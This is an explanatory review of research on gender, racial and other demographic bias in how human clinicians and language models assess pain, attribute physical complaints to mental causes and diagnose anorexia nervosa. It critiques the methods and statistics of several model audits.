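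Other experiments found the opposite or had mixed results. In *The relationship between different facets of empathy, pain perception and compassion fatigue*, about 1,200 physicians rated female patients' pain slightly higher than male patients' pain, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. The difference came mainly from the female physicians. *Medical student perceptions of gender and pain* reviewed nine studies, eight of which concluded that gender influenced how students perceived pain, but it describes only two as finding that students gave women lower ratings for an otherwise identical case. *International perspective on healthcare provider gender bias in musculoskeletal pain management* found that clinicians more often saw women's pain as exaggerated or psychosomatic, but it also includes a study in which clinicians considered women credible.

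The clinician's sex does not have a consistent effect either. In a 2014 study by Hirsh and colleagues, health professionals assessed simulated patients with low back pain. Only the female professionals gave higher ratings to antidepressants and mental health referral for female patients. This need not contradict the physician study, since a doctor can believe that a woman is in severe pain and also think she is depressed. But it makes it doubtful that matching patients with clinicians of the same sex, one of the remedies Guzikevits and colleagues suggest, would solve the problem. In their own data, female doctors also prescribed less pain relief to women.

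The evidence that women often receive less pain relief is therefore stronger than the evidence that clinicians everywhere perceive women's pain as milder. Some of the gap in pain relief may come from decisions made after a clinician has accepted that the pain is real.

### Race and pain

American studies have also found a racial disparity in pain relief, which is at least as well documented as the gender disparity. *Racial Disparities in Opioid Analgesia Administration Among Adult Emergency Department Patients* cites a meta-analysis in which non-White emergency patients were less likely than White patients to receive any pain relief, and less likely to receive opioids.

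One explanation is that some clinicians hold false beliefs about Black people's bodies. Hoffman and colleagues (2016) asked medical students and residents to rate the pain of a Black patient and a White patient, and then to judge whether statements about biological differences between the races were true. Half of the White trainees endorsed false statements. Those who did rated the Black patient's pain lower and made less accurate treatment recommendations.

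Some of the experimental evidence is fragile. *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain* reports lower pain ratings for Black people in a study that recruited 56 nurses and nursing students. This result excludes 13 participants who guessed the hypothesis, and the difference was no longer significant when they were included.

Tests that vary only sex could miss a bias that mainly affects Black women, so most audits of language models test combinations of race and sex.

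### Tests of earlier models

*Q-Pain* (Logé, Dadey and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of cases that later researchers have reused. A clinician wrote 55 vignettes about pain from cancer, surgery and other causes, and in 50 of them the right answer is to offer an opioid. Logé and colleagues wrote each of these 50 in eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, with a matching first name. They then asked GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, whether to prescribe, and recorded the probability of a "No" rather than counting the answers.

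GPT-3's average probability of refusing treatment was 26.1% for women and 25.2% for men. It was highest for Black women, at 26.6%, and lowest for White men, at 24.8%. This gap of less than two percentage points was statistically significant and ran in the same direction as the human disparities. The probability of refusal was below 50% for every patient, so if GPT-3 had always given its most likely answer, it would have offered treatment to everyone. GPT-2 showed less sign of bias against women, and its probability of refusal was highest for Asian men.

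Both models predate the training that teaches a model to behave as a careful assistant. *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations* (Young, Enichen and colleagues, 2024), from the Boston hospital system Mass General Brigham, tested two models that had received it, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. The researchers took 40 real hospital cases, removed every reference to race and sex, and wrote a version of each case for every combination of six racial groups and two sexes. Each model assessed all 480 versions. Neither the pain ratings nor the opioid recommendations varied with race or sex.

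According to Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences*, GPT-4 most often rated the pain "severe" and Gemini most often rated it "moderate". But Gemini had about twice GPT-4's odds of recommending a strong opioid. A high pain rating from a model is therefore a poor guide to the treatment it will recommend.

Young and colleagues, a team in Boston, proposed that language models might help doctors treat patients more equally. Their result is encouraging, but it supports that idea less strongly than it appears to. Richard Young and Alice Matthews, from an unrelated group, point out that the Boston team did not measure the models' noise floor, so nobody knows how large a bias the study could have missed.

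Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, compared models with people more directly. They repeated Hoffman's experiment with GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, using the answers of 222 trainees as the clinical baseline. For each trainee, they created a "twin" by giving the model the trainee's age, sex and year of training. Gemini Pro endorsed 24% of the false statements about race, compared with 12% for the trainees and 9% for GPT-4. Neither the models nor the trainees gave significantly different average pain ratings to Black and White patients. But higher rates of false belief were associated with lower odds of a high pain rating for Black patients, and this association did not differ detectably between people and models.

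That result is a reason not to test only for an average difference. Such a test would have found no bias in Hoffman's trainees, although some of them held beliefs that lowered their ratings of Black patients. The estimate is imprecise, with an odds ratio of 0.09 and a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.64.

### An audit of 17 models

The most careful test so far is Young and Matthews's November 2026 audit. It began with four open-weight models, which hospitals can download and run on their own computers. The models assessed six cases of acute pain, including a kidney stone, a broken thigh bone and a migraine. Each case appeared with eight identities, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. One version of the prompt stated the patient's race and sex, and another gave only a name. The models had to return a pain score from 0 to 10, a type of painkiller and a one-sentence reason,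 all in a fixed format.

Young and Matthews compared the models' answers for each identity with their answers for a White man, using the same case and the same random seed. A language model chooses its words partly at random, and the seed is a number meant to fix those choices, so less of the difference between two answers with the same seed should be due to chance. In practice, this helped with most of the models that ran locally but did little for many of the others.

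In a pilot run, when a case included the patient's own pain rating, such as 9 out of 10, two of the models returned exactly that number every time, and the other two did so in 83% and 61% of answers. Young and Matthews removed the ratings, reasoning that a copied number cannot reveal a bias in assessment. Still, a model that repeats the patient's rating has not discounted it, whereas the nurses in the earlier experiment lowered a 9 when the patient was a woman.

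The second part of the audit covered 17 models, some run under more than one setting (for example, with step-by-step reasoning on and off), for a total of 24 configurations. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are relatively small and cheap, as well as open-weight models of many sizes. All 24 configurations assessed the six cases, and 17 of them also assessed the 50 Q-Pain cases.

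Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons between a White man and a patient of another identity. Some of that many comparisons will look significant by chance, so they applied a correction that limits the share of false positives. Twenty-five comparisons were significant before the correction and none were after it. Women did not receive consistently higher or lower pain scores than men, whether the prompt stated their sex or implied it.

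Pain scores in the audit were nearly equal across demographic groups, which is a stronger result than finding no significant difference. All 574 differences in severity passed an equivalence test with a margin of one point, half the change that researchers usually consider important to patients with chronic pain. On the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences passed with a margin of a quarter of a point. This is partly because the medical details almost entirely determined the scores. The smallest model, Llama 3.2, gave each of the six cases one fixed score whoever the patient was. It treated patients equally in these cases, but this is little evidence of what it would do if the details left more room for judgement.

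The results for opioids are less reassuring. With only six cases, the first part of the audit could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. On the Q-Pain cases, 229 of 238 differences in how often the models offered an opioid were equivalent to zero within 10 points, and 170 were equivalent within 5. Equivalence within 10 points rules out a bias as large as the 11-point gap Chen's study found in an emergency department, but not one nearly as large. Nine of the 17 configurations offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, because the Q-Pain cases describe people who clearly need one. Bias could be easier to find in cases where a reasonable doctor might hesitate.

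The results of Logé and colleagues and of Young and Matthews are more compatible than they look, because the two studies measured different things. Logé and colleagues read tiny shifts in probability directly from GPT-3, while Young and Matthews counted final answers, three for each version of a case. For GPT-3, the gap between Black women and White men was at most about 2.8 percentage points, even at the upper end of a cautious confidence interval, and a gap that small would pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. Young and Matthews think the simplest reading of the studies so far is that GPT-3 was biased and later training removed the bias. Current models may have improved, but a bias as small as GPT-3's could also remain.

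The few racial differences that Young and Matthews detected were the opposite of the human pattern. Six comparisons remained significant under a separate correction within each configuration, and in all six a Black patient received a higher pain score or more opioid offers than the White man. With reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black patients about 10 percentage points more often. All six differences occurred when the prompt stated the patient's race, which fits Young and Matthews's untested idea that training makes models careful with explicit labels. Across the panel, the typical difference in pain scores between Black and White patients was only a few hundredths of a point.

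Google's Gemma 3 gave lower pain ratings to Greg Baker, one of the two White men's names, than to any other name. That one name accounted for most of the model's apparent tendency to rate White men's pain lower than everyone else's. The other White man's name, Todd Walsh, received ratings much like the rest. If the audit had used only one name per group, it could have reported the effect of a single name as a bias against White men.

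In these tests, the recommended treatment depended far more on the model than on the patient's race or sex. On the same Q-Pain cases, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose for the White man ranged from 6% with Gemma 3 to 93% with Llama 3.2. Results could also vary with how a single model was run. A compressed copy of Gemma 3 on a local computer recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points less often than a fuller copy hosted by an outside company, although the two setups also differed in other technical details.

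Young and Matthews did not preregister either part of the audit, and they wrote their hypotheses after seeing the first results. This makes the audit exploratory, though it matters less for a null result than it would for a surprising positive one. No clinician reviewed the six original cases.

### What a single structured answer leaves out

Each model in the audit received a complete case description and gave one short answer, but much of the unequal treatment of women in pain occurs before a case is complete. In the emergency departments that Guzikevits and colleagues studied, nurses recorded women's pain scores less often than men's. In the articles that Samulowitz and colleagues reviewed, doctors doubted women because of how they looked. When a vignette reports a deformed thigh or blood in the urine, the model doesn't have to decide whether to believe the patient. To test for disbelief,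 researchers would need cases in which the main evidence is the patient's word.

Models can also recommend different treatment for patients whose pain they score equally. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Pain Management*, gave ten models 1,000 cases of acute pain, each in one version with no stated identity and 33 versions that added details such as race, income or homelessness. The models' pain scores were almost identical across groups, perhaps partly because each case stated the patient's own rating. But in cases without cancer, they recommended opioids for 38% of patients with no stated identity, 36% of those with low incomes and 41% of homeless patients. They were also more likely to attribute pain to psychological stress in some marginalised groups.

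The differences in opioid recommendations were small, and the main findings are not specifically about women, but they show why a test that measures only pain scores can miss unequal treatment. The models also tended to recommend more opioids to patients described as Black and homeless, the opposite of the usual disparity among human clinicians, while rating the same patients as more likely to misuse drugs.

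Some evidence of bias against women comes from models that Young and Matthews did not test. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* measured how strongly Chinese language models agreed with statements about a patient's needs. In one case their average agreement on pain treatment was 4.25 for male patients and 4.12 for female patients, and in another it was 3.24 and 3.07. Both differences were statistically significant and in the same direction as the human bias, but they were small compared with the spread of the models' answers. Agreement scores also don't directly measure what a model would prescribe.

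A fixed format also hides how a model talks to the patient. Two answers can give the same pain score and the same drug, but one may be warmer or imply that the patient is worrying too much. Young and Matthews stored the models' one-sentence reasons but did not analyse them. Longer answers leave more room for stereotypes. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, for which testers tried to provoke inappropriate answers, one reply about pain included unrequested claims that women tend to report more intense pain and that people of African descent may respond differently to opioids. Such claims can mislead a doctor about an individual patient even when they have some basis in averages.

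Long conversations are even harder to test. Someone who describes pain to a chatbot may mention stress, a bad night's sleep or an earlier doctor who found nothing wrong, and each of the chatbot's replies affects what the person says next. If the chatbot were slightly more likely to ask women about their mood and men about their injury, the difference would be hard to detect in its first reply. After ten exchanges, however, a woman's conversation could contain a detailed account of her anxiety and little about where she feels pain.

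## Physical complaints attributed to mental illness or played down

Diagnostic overshadowing occurs when a known psychiatric history, or an assumption about the patient, leads a clinician to miss a physical illness. A doctor who knows that a patient has panic attacks may blame new breathlessness on another attack and never look for a blood clot in the lungs. The psychiatric diagnosis may be correct even though the new symptom has a different cause. Clinicians can make a similar mistake when the patient has no psychiatric history, if they assume that certain groups of people are anxious or exaggerate. Many women in pain say their doctors assume this about them.

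### Heart symptoms in women

Much of this research concerns heart disease. Early in the debate, Healy coined the term "Yentl syndrome" for the idea that a woman with heart symptoms has to behave like a man to get the same tests and treatment. Yentl is a fictional woman who disguises herself as a man to study. According to *Gender bias revisited*, many later reports found that doctors treated men earlier and more aggressively than women with similar symptoms, but other researchers found no such bias.

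Heart disease and anxiety can feel alike. *Gender bias revisited* cites evidence that among people who sought care for chest pain on their own initiative, women were more likely than men to have heart symptoms that an anxiety disorder could also cause. A doctor who went by symptoms alone would therefore suspect anxiety more often in women, and would miss some women's heart disease even while applying the same standard to everyone.

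A vignette avoids this problem because it keeps the symptoms the same. In *Females at a Clear Disadvantage with Postoperative Myocardial Infarction Symptoms*, Guethoff, Kraft and colleagues (2024) studied whether surgeons recognise a heart attack after an operation. Their online survey randomly presented the patient as a man or a woman, and they analysed 205 responses. At the first question, 55.6% of respondents shown the man recognised the heart attack, compared with 32.0% of those shown the woman. Respondents ordered heart tests in 94% of cases when the patient was a man and 76% when the patient was a woman.

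Respondents left out the tests that would confirm or rule out a heart attack four times as often for the woman (24% against 6%). If heart attacks are less common in women like her, a surgeon has some reason to consider other diagnoses first, but that is a poor reason to skip those tests. The experiment is good evidence of bias but not direct evidence of overshadowing, because the surgeons may have thought the woman was anxious or may have pictured heart attacks as a male illness.

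Differences in routine triage, where staff decide who needs care first, may be much smaller. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews cite a counterfactual analysis that used a language model to study more than 150,000 emergency admissions at Bordeaux University Hospital. Identical cases received a less urgent score about 2.1% more often when the patient was presented as female than as male.

### Psychiatric history in emergency triage

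Testing a model for overshadowing is harder than testing it for racial bias, because a patient's race should rarely affect how urgent a case is, while a psychiatric history can be medically relevant. Some psychiatric drugs affect the heart, and a confused patient who has attempted suicide before may have taken an overdose. A model may therefore be right to change its urgency rating when a psychiatric history is added to a case, so the flip rate alone is weak evidence of overshadowing.

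One solution is to compare the model's priorities with what happened to the patients. If a patient the model moved down the queue turns out to have been seriously ill, the change was harmful, whatever the reasoning behind it. Jarrett, Yun and colleagues (2026) took an approach of this kind in *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*. According to Young and Matthews, who summarise the results in their audit of pain management, a psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, as did homelessness, substance use, age and a record of frequent visits, but race, language and insurance status did not.

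Developers may have trained models to be careful about race without doing the same for psychiatric diagnoses or homelessness, though nobody appears to have tested this explanation. A model that ignored race but mishandled patients with a psychiatric history would still harm a larger share of Black patients, because American clinicians diagnose schizophrenia more often in Black patients, and some of those diagnoses are probably wrong. A counterfactual pair that changed only the patient's race would not detect this harm, because both copies would contain the same history.

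Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, asked ten models to assign urgency levels to children's emergency cases, changing one fact about the patient at a time. One version mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis or hospital stay, and another stated that the patient had no psychiatric history. The second version serves as a control because any added sentence can change a model's answer. If "no psychiatric history" shifts the urgency rating as often as a diagnosis does, the diagnosis itself may not be the cause.

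### The patient's manner and other people's opinions

Language models can attribute physical symptoms to mental causes even when the patient has no psychiatric diagnosis. *AI-assisted rheumatology triage changes with referral framing* (Omar, Naffaa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with referrals to rheumatologists, who treat arthritis and autoimmune diseases. These illnesses often begin with vague symptoms, such as tiredness and aching, that are easy to mistake for stress. Physicians wrote 30 vignettes, and the researchers rephrased each one three times. They varied the patient's demographics, the patient's manner and the wording of the referral note while keeping the clinical facts unchanged. Five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered more than 200,000 queries.

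The patient's manner had a large effect on the models' answers, while race, socioeconomic status and a language barrier had no detectable effect. The researchers had expected demographic details to distort the answers most. The models attributed symptoms to psychological causes in 4.5% of answers when the case had no added description, and in 13.1% when it described the patient as anxious. The odds of a psychological explanation were 3.2 times as high for an anxious patient as for a stoic one.

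Of these experiments, this one comes closest to diagnostic overshadowing, and the models err in the same direction as humans. An anxious manner is weak evidence of a psychological cause, so a small shift might be defensible. But anxiety does not make a patient's joints any less inflamed, and people with a painful, unexplained illness have good reason to be anxious.

The finding also suggests how a model could treat women worse without responding to their sex. If doctors write "anxious" more often in women's notes than in men's, a model influenced by that word will more often attribute women's symptoms to psychological causes. A test that changed only "she" to "he" would leave "anxious" in both versions of the note and show no difference.

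When the referring doctor's note was dismissive, the models' answers agreed less with the experts', mainly because the models rated the case as less urgent. A specialist who relied on such a model would see the referring doctor's doubts repeated in what appeared to be an independent assessment.

Something similar can happen to people who consult a chatbot themselves. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of the health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers wrote 60 vignettes and presented each under 16 conditions, for 960 responses. When the patient's family or friends made light of the symptoms, the odds of a changed recommendation in borderline cases were 11.7 times as high (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most changes were towards less urgent care.

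The interval is wide, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but even the lower end is large. The patient's race and sex had no significant effect, although the test was too imprecise to rule out clinically important differences. As with the word "anxious", a tool that gives weight to relatives' reassurance could still disadvantage any group whose complaints relatives tend to dismiss.

### Milder descriptions of women's needs

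A model can also play down a complaint without making a diagnosis. Hospitals and care services use language models to summarise long records, and a busy reader may see only the summary. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether such summaries depend on the patient's gender. The test used real descriptions of older people's care needs, which social workers in a London borough wrote between 2010 and 2020.

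Rickman used Meta's Llama 3 to make a copy of each description with the gender swapped, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Rickman left out texts that would not make sense for the other sex, such as one mentioning a mastectomy. A program then checked that the two versions matched in length, sentence by sentence. This left 617 pairs, which four models summarised at six lengths. The models were Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and BART and T5, both from 2019.

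Gemma described men's needs more directly. Its summaries used the word "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and 18 of the 19 uses of "disabled" referred to men. A man had a "complex medical history", while a woman with the same conditions had a "medical history". In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". Overall, men's summaries used words about physical health about 5% more often and words about mental health about 8% more often.

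The model probably left out women's illnesses rather than inventing illnesses for men. Rickman searched for 54 medical terms in both the original descriptions and the summaries, and found only 18 cases across all four models in which a summary contained a term that the original did not.

Gemma's summaries of women were also more positive in tone, according to two automatic measures. Councils allocate care according to need, so a positive summary can leave someone without a service, although the same tone would look like a bias in women's favour in many other settings. Gemma often described women as managing well "despite" their impairments, which gives a care manager a reason to assign them lower priority.

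Gemma played down women's physical complaints, as people tend to do, but it also played down their mental health, which doesn't fit the stereotype that women's problems are in their heads. One summary said a man was receiving care under the Mental Health Act, the law that allows compulsory psychiatric treatment in England. The woman's version said a specialist nurse managed her care.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure. Its counts of words about physical and mental health differed by less than 1% between men and women, which is more reassuring than a non-significant result alone. However, Rickman notes that other researchers have found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia articles. Both 2024 models were small, and newer ones could behave differently. The study did not measure whether care managers who read Gemma's summaries would give women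 less care. Social workers assess people in person, which should correct some wrong impressions, though Rickman doubts it would correct them all.

### Too many mental health assessments

Other tests have found models recommending mental health care too readily. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes an experiment that Omar, Soffer and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine*. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, repeating each case with 32 different patient backgrounds but the same clinical details. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations on urgency, tests, treatment and mental health evaluation, all for the same 1,000 cases.

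Some models recommended more care, especially mental health evaluations, because of the patient's background and without a medical reason. The difference was largest for some LGBTQIA+ patients, for whom models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as for other groups, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Patients' backgrounds affected the recommendations of all nine models, and the effects remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

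That ratio compares groups of patients with each other, so it does not show how many of the assessments were unnecessary. It does not give absolute rates either, since a sixfold difference could mean 1% and 6% or 10% and 60%. Depression may be more common among LGBTQIA+ people, but that could more easily justify a brief question about mood than a sixfold difference in referrals for emergency patients whose clinical details are identical.

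In the same experiment, models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes, and recommended no further tests more often for those with low incomes. The rheumatology study detected no effect of socioeconomic status. It used different models and only 30 original vignettes, so it could have missed an effect that a test with 1,000 cases would find.

Overshadowing can be fatal, for example when a clinician mistakes a heart attack for panic. Over-referral usually wastes time and money, and may insult someone who came about a broken wrist and was referred for a mental health assessment because they are gay. It becomes dangerous if the assessment replaces the physical examination. That doesn't seem to have been the general pattern in the *Nature Medicine* experiment, because models also sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care and invasive procedures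 more often. But these are averages across groups, so they can't show whether it happened in individual answers. Researchers would need to count how often a model recommends a mental health assessment together with the appropriate physical tests, and how often it recommends the assessment alone.

An unnecessary assessment can also do harm later, because it leaves a psychiatric entry in the patient's record. At the patient's next emergency department visit, that entry may lead a clinician or a triage model to rate a physical illness as less serious.

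## Anorexia nervosa in men and in Black, Latino and Asian patients

The usual complaint about the diagnosis of anorexia nervosa is that clinicians miss it in people they don't expect to have it. People with anorexia restrict their eating until their weight is dangerously low, and they typically fear gaining weight and have a distorted view of their bodies. *Hiding in plain sight* (2024) reports that eating disorders have the second highest death rate of any psychiatric disorder, and that the prevailing image of a patient is still a rich, White, emaciated woman.

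### The expected patient

The stereotype of anorexia nervosa as a young woman's illness is as old as the diagnosis. William Gull, the English physician who named the illness in 1874, had written a year earlier that it mostly affected women between 15 and 23, and did not mention men, according to *What can we learn from the history of male anorexia nervosa?* Researchers later recruited mainly White women. *The impact of weight and race on perceptions of anorexia nervosa* (2025) suggests that this choice both reflected and strengthened the stereotype.

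Anorexia seems to be more common in women, but estimates of the difference vary. *Gender Differences in a Cohort of Children with Eating Disorders* (2025) cites reviews that put its prevalence at 1.4% in women and 0.2% in men, which would make about one in eight people with anorexia male. The history of male anorexia puts the share at three in ten, although men make up only a tenth of those diagnosed. These estimates depend on how well researchers recognise the illness in men. A clinician unsure about a case therefore has some reason to suspect anorexia more readily in a woman, but no reason to dismiss it in a man.

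Until 2013, the DSM made this worse by requiring women to have stopped menstruating, a sign that men cannot show. *The Emergence of (Male) Eating Disorders as a Clinical Entity* (2025) notes that the DSM-5 dropped this requirement. Men's symptoms can also differ from the textbook description. According to *Gender differences in eating disorders* (2025), many men with eating disorders want to be muscular rather than thin, and hide the illness behind strict diets and intense sport. Men with eating disorders use vomiting, laxatives and diuretics about half as often as women do. Care can be unequal even after a diagnosis. *Screening, assessment and diagnosis in the eating disorders*, a rapid review, cites a study in which clinicians referred male patients to specialist services less often than female patients.

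Racial groups appear to differ more in diagnosis and care than in rates of illness. Large studies have found eating disorders to be at least as common in other racial and ethnic groups as in White people, according to *Black, Indigenous, and People of Color (BIPOC) and Eating Disorders*, a page published by the US charity NEDA. This finding covers eating disorders in general and may not hold for anorexia alone. *The impact of weight and race* reports that people from racial and ethnic minorities are half as likely as White people to receive a diagnosis or treatment.

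Not every study finds such a gap. *Who gets treated for an eating disorder?* found no link between race and treatment in a national sample of US women, but very few of the women were non-White. They were also mostly middle-class, which may be why the study found no effect of income. The paper cites a large student survey in which Asian and Hispanic students were more likely than White students to have symptoms and less likely to have a diagnosis.

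### Experiments with clinicians

The best-known experiments concern a fictional 16-year-old called Mary. In *The impact of racial stereotypes on eating disorder recognition*, Gordon, Perez and Joiner (2002) showed 160 students a journal entry about Mary's eating and schoolwork, changing only whether she was White, Black or Hispanic. The students recognised an eating disorder more often when Mary was White.

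In 2006, Gordon and different colleagues gave Mary's story to clinicians. According to NEDA, 44% of the clinicians judged Mary's eating to be a problem when she was described as White, 41% when she was described as Hispanic and 17% when she was described as Black. They were also less likely to recommend professional help when she was Black. Because the symptoms were identical, this is diagnostic bias in the strict sense. The clinicians judged Mary almost the same way whether she was Hispanic or White, so the bias was not against minorities in general. Most of them also missed the problem when she was White.

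*Race and Diagnosis* (Swenson, 2009) reports that the clinicians in that experiment also filled in a questionnaire about Mary's symptoms as if they were Mary, and their severity ratings did not differ by Mary's race. They apparently noticed the same symptoms but were less willing to call them a problem in a Black girl.

Swenson repeated the experiment with 34 social workers and added an Asian version of Mary. All of them noticed something wrong with Mary's eating. Eight of the 12 who read the White version named an eating disorder, as did 5 of the 11 who read the Black version and 3 of the 11 who read the Asian version. The differences were not statistically significant, but with 11 or 12 readers per version, only a very large difference would have been significant.

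A larger British study supports the result for Asian patients. In *Mental Health Practitioners' Recognition of Disordered Eating*, Chaudary (2017) surveyed 156 practitioners and indicated the patient's race with a photograph instead of a label. The practitioners were less likely to recognize anorexia in a South Asian woman than in a White woman with the same symptoms, and more likely to see bulimia, in which people binge and then try to undo it. Their treatment recommendations for the two women did not differ significantly.

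*The Impact of Client Weight and Ethnicity on Counselors' Evaluation* (McAshan, 2018) reports another experiment, which varied a client's weight and whether she was White, Black or Hispanic. Counsellors rated the problem as more severe when the client weighed less, but her race made no difference.

Evidence from real patients is closer to Gordon's result. Psychotherapy Bulletin's *Identifying Eating Disorders in Latinas* cites a 2003 study by Becker and colleagues in which clinicians recognised eating disorders less often in minority women, even when the women reported equally severe symptoms. In *A qualitative study of perceived social barriers to care for eating disorders*, a Black woman recalled that her psychologist did not believe she had an eating disorder because she did not fit the stereotype. She left treatment and became wary of telling anyone else.

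The experiments give reasonable but not uniform evidence that clinicians overlook eating disorders in Black and Asian women. The evidence for Latino patients is weaker, and the evidence for men comes mainly from diagnosis rates, diagnostic criteria and referrals.

### A test of ten model configurations

People with eating disorders increasingly ask chatbots for advice and support, according to *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026). A chatbot that reproduces clinicians' expectations about who gets an eating disorder could tell a Black woman or a poor man who has one that the problem is something else. McCalla and colleagues carried out the largest test of this risk.

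The researchers combined two genders, four racial or ethnic groups, three age groups, two income levels, two levels of English and two kinds of neighbourhood to make 192 patient identities. For each identity, they wrote a clear and an ambiguous case in each of three styles: a conversational one, a clinical one, and a more formal one centred on the patient's experience. They sent all 1,152 vignettes to ten model configurations, a cheaper and a more capable one from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek.

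The clear vignettes described people who, for example, skipped most meals, counted every calorie and feared gaining weight despite medical warnings. The models diagnosed anorexia in almost 100% of these vignettes, regardless of the patient's race or gender.

The ambiguous vignettes used vaguer or conflicting evidence, which leaves more room for a patient's identity to affect the diagnosis. The models diagnosed anorexia in 23.6% of these cases on average, with rates of 46.4% for Asian patients, 25.4% for White patients, 15.6% for Black patients and 7.4% for Latino patients. Many of the other diagnoses were depression, which the models gave to 71% of Latino patients, 62% of Black patients and 24.8% of White patients. The adjusted odds ratios for depression relative to White patients were 9.57 for Latino patients and, as discussed earlier, 6.09 for Black patients.

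The lower rates of anorexia for Black and Latino patients match the human stereotype. A smaller difference by income also matches it, with anorexia diagnosed in 20.1% of poorer patients and 27.2% of richer ones. The result for Asian patients is the opposite of what Chaudary found among British practitioners. McCalla and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned a cultural association between Asian people and thinness.

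The gender result also seems to reverse the human pattern. The models diagnosed anorexia in 29.8% of men and 17.5% of women, although the illness is more common in women. Two of the cheaper models, from Meta and Mistral, however, diagnosed it more often in women.

### What the averages conceal

These averages hide a strange difference between White men and White women. The models gave 720 answers to ambiguous vignettes for each combination of race and gender, and none of the 720 for White women was depression. All the depression diagnoses among White patients therefore went to men, so the models diagnosed depression in about half of their answers about White men.

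McCalla and colleagues also fitted a model that allowed the effect of race to differ between men and women. Among men, the odds ratio for a depression diagnosis in Black patients compared with White patients was 0.48, so Black men were less likely than White men to receive that diagnosis. The pooled odds ratio of 6.09 comes entirely from women.

The published figures are enough to estimate the rate for each group. If about half of the White men received a depression diagnosis, their odds were about 1. Multiplying by 0.48 gives Black men odds of 0.48, or a rate of about a third. For the rate among all Black patients to reach 62%, the rate among Black women must have been about 90%. Similar calculations give the other figures in this table, which are approximate except for the zero for White women and the anorexia rates for Latino patients.

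| Patients | Anorexia | Depression | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 35% | 50% | 15% |
| White women | 15% | 0% | 85% |
| Black men | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| Black women | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Latino men | 1% | 95% | 5% |
| Latino women | 14% | 50% | 35% |
| Asian men | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Asian women | 30% | 10% | 60% |

No familiar stereotype predicts the results in this table. Changing the patient from a White man to a White woman removes every diagnosis of depression, while changing a Black man to a Black woman makes that diagnosis almost certain. The zero rate for White women is also surprisingly consistent across the models. The cheaper Llama model diagnosed depression in 62.2% of all the ambiguous vignettes but never in those about a White woman, so its rate for everyone else must have been about 71%.

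The models may really respond this strongly to combinations of race and gender, or some groups may have received different clinical texts. McCalla and colleagues state that the text stayed the same whichever attribute they varied. If so, there can be only three ambiguous texts, one for each writing style. Changing one attribute at a time can turn any of the 192 identities into any other, so all 192 must share the same text within each style.

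In that case, the 576 ambiguous vignettes would be three stories with 192 introductions each. The comparison between groups would be fair, but it would show only how the models respond to those three stories. The confidence interval for the odds ratio of 6.09 (5.13 to 7.24) would be far too narrow to apply to other cases, because the analysis allowed for differences between models but not between stories.

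If there are more than three ambiguous texts, some identities must have received different ones. In one vignette in the article, the patient "denies preoccupation with food or weight". Other ambiguous phrases quoted there describe patients who seem preoccupied with monitoring what they eat and worry about gaining weight. A doctor would reasonably be more likely to suspect anorexia in the second kind of patient, whatever their race. If one group received more texts of that kind, the effect of the wording could be mistaken for bias.

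The article does not give the number of distinct texts, but McCalla and colleagues say that all the vignettes are in a public repository. A reader could settle the question by grouping the ambiguous vignettes by clinical text and counting how often each text appears for each race and gender. This check is essential because of the zero for White women, and the odds ratios are provisional without it.

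### What counts as a missed diagnosis

Even if the texts were identical, it is not obvious which patients the models misdiagnosed. The patient in the printed ambiguous vignette has lost weight and become withdrawn after a stressful event, has little appetite and shows no unusual concern about body image. Depression is a sensible diagnosis. Anorexia is possible, since people with the illness often play it down, but the vignette contains little positive evidence of it. A difference between groups would still be bias, but the models might be overdiagnosing anorexia in Asian men rather than missing it in Black women.

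The gender result also depends on how the researchers grouped the answers. They counted atypical anorexia, in which people have the other features of anorexia without being underweight, as "other". They also counted avoidant/restrictive food intake disorder separately. That disorder, in which people eat too little for reasons unrelated to weight or body shape, fits the printed vignette well. A model that gave either answer would have recognised an eating disorder but would not have added to the anorexia rate.

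Counting all eating disorder diagnoses in each group, not only anorexia, would better test whether the models miss these illnesses, and it could reverse the conclusion about men and women. Depression made up 37.4% of the answers for women and 49.1% for men, so up to 62.6% of women and 50.9% of men could have received an eating disorder diagnosis. If most of the remaining answers for White women were eating disorders, the models would reproduce the human expectation that such patients are White women, even though they diagnosed anorexia itself more often in White men. The racial bias among women would also be larger, because the models diagnosed almost every Black woman with depression.

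### The effect of a single answer

McCalla and colleagues told the models to reply with only the most likely diagnosis. The prompt gave major depressive disorder, anorexia nervosa and generalised anxiety disorder as examples of the format. Two of these were the outcomes the study measured, so the examples may have made the models more likely to give them. The examples were the same for every group, so they cannot alone explain a difference between groups, but they could have made one larger.

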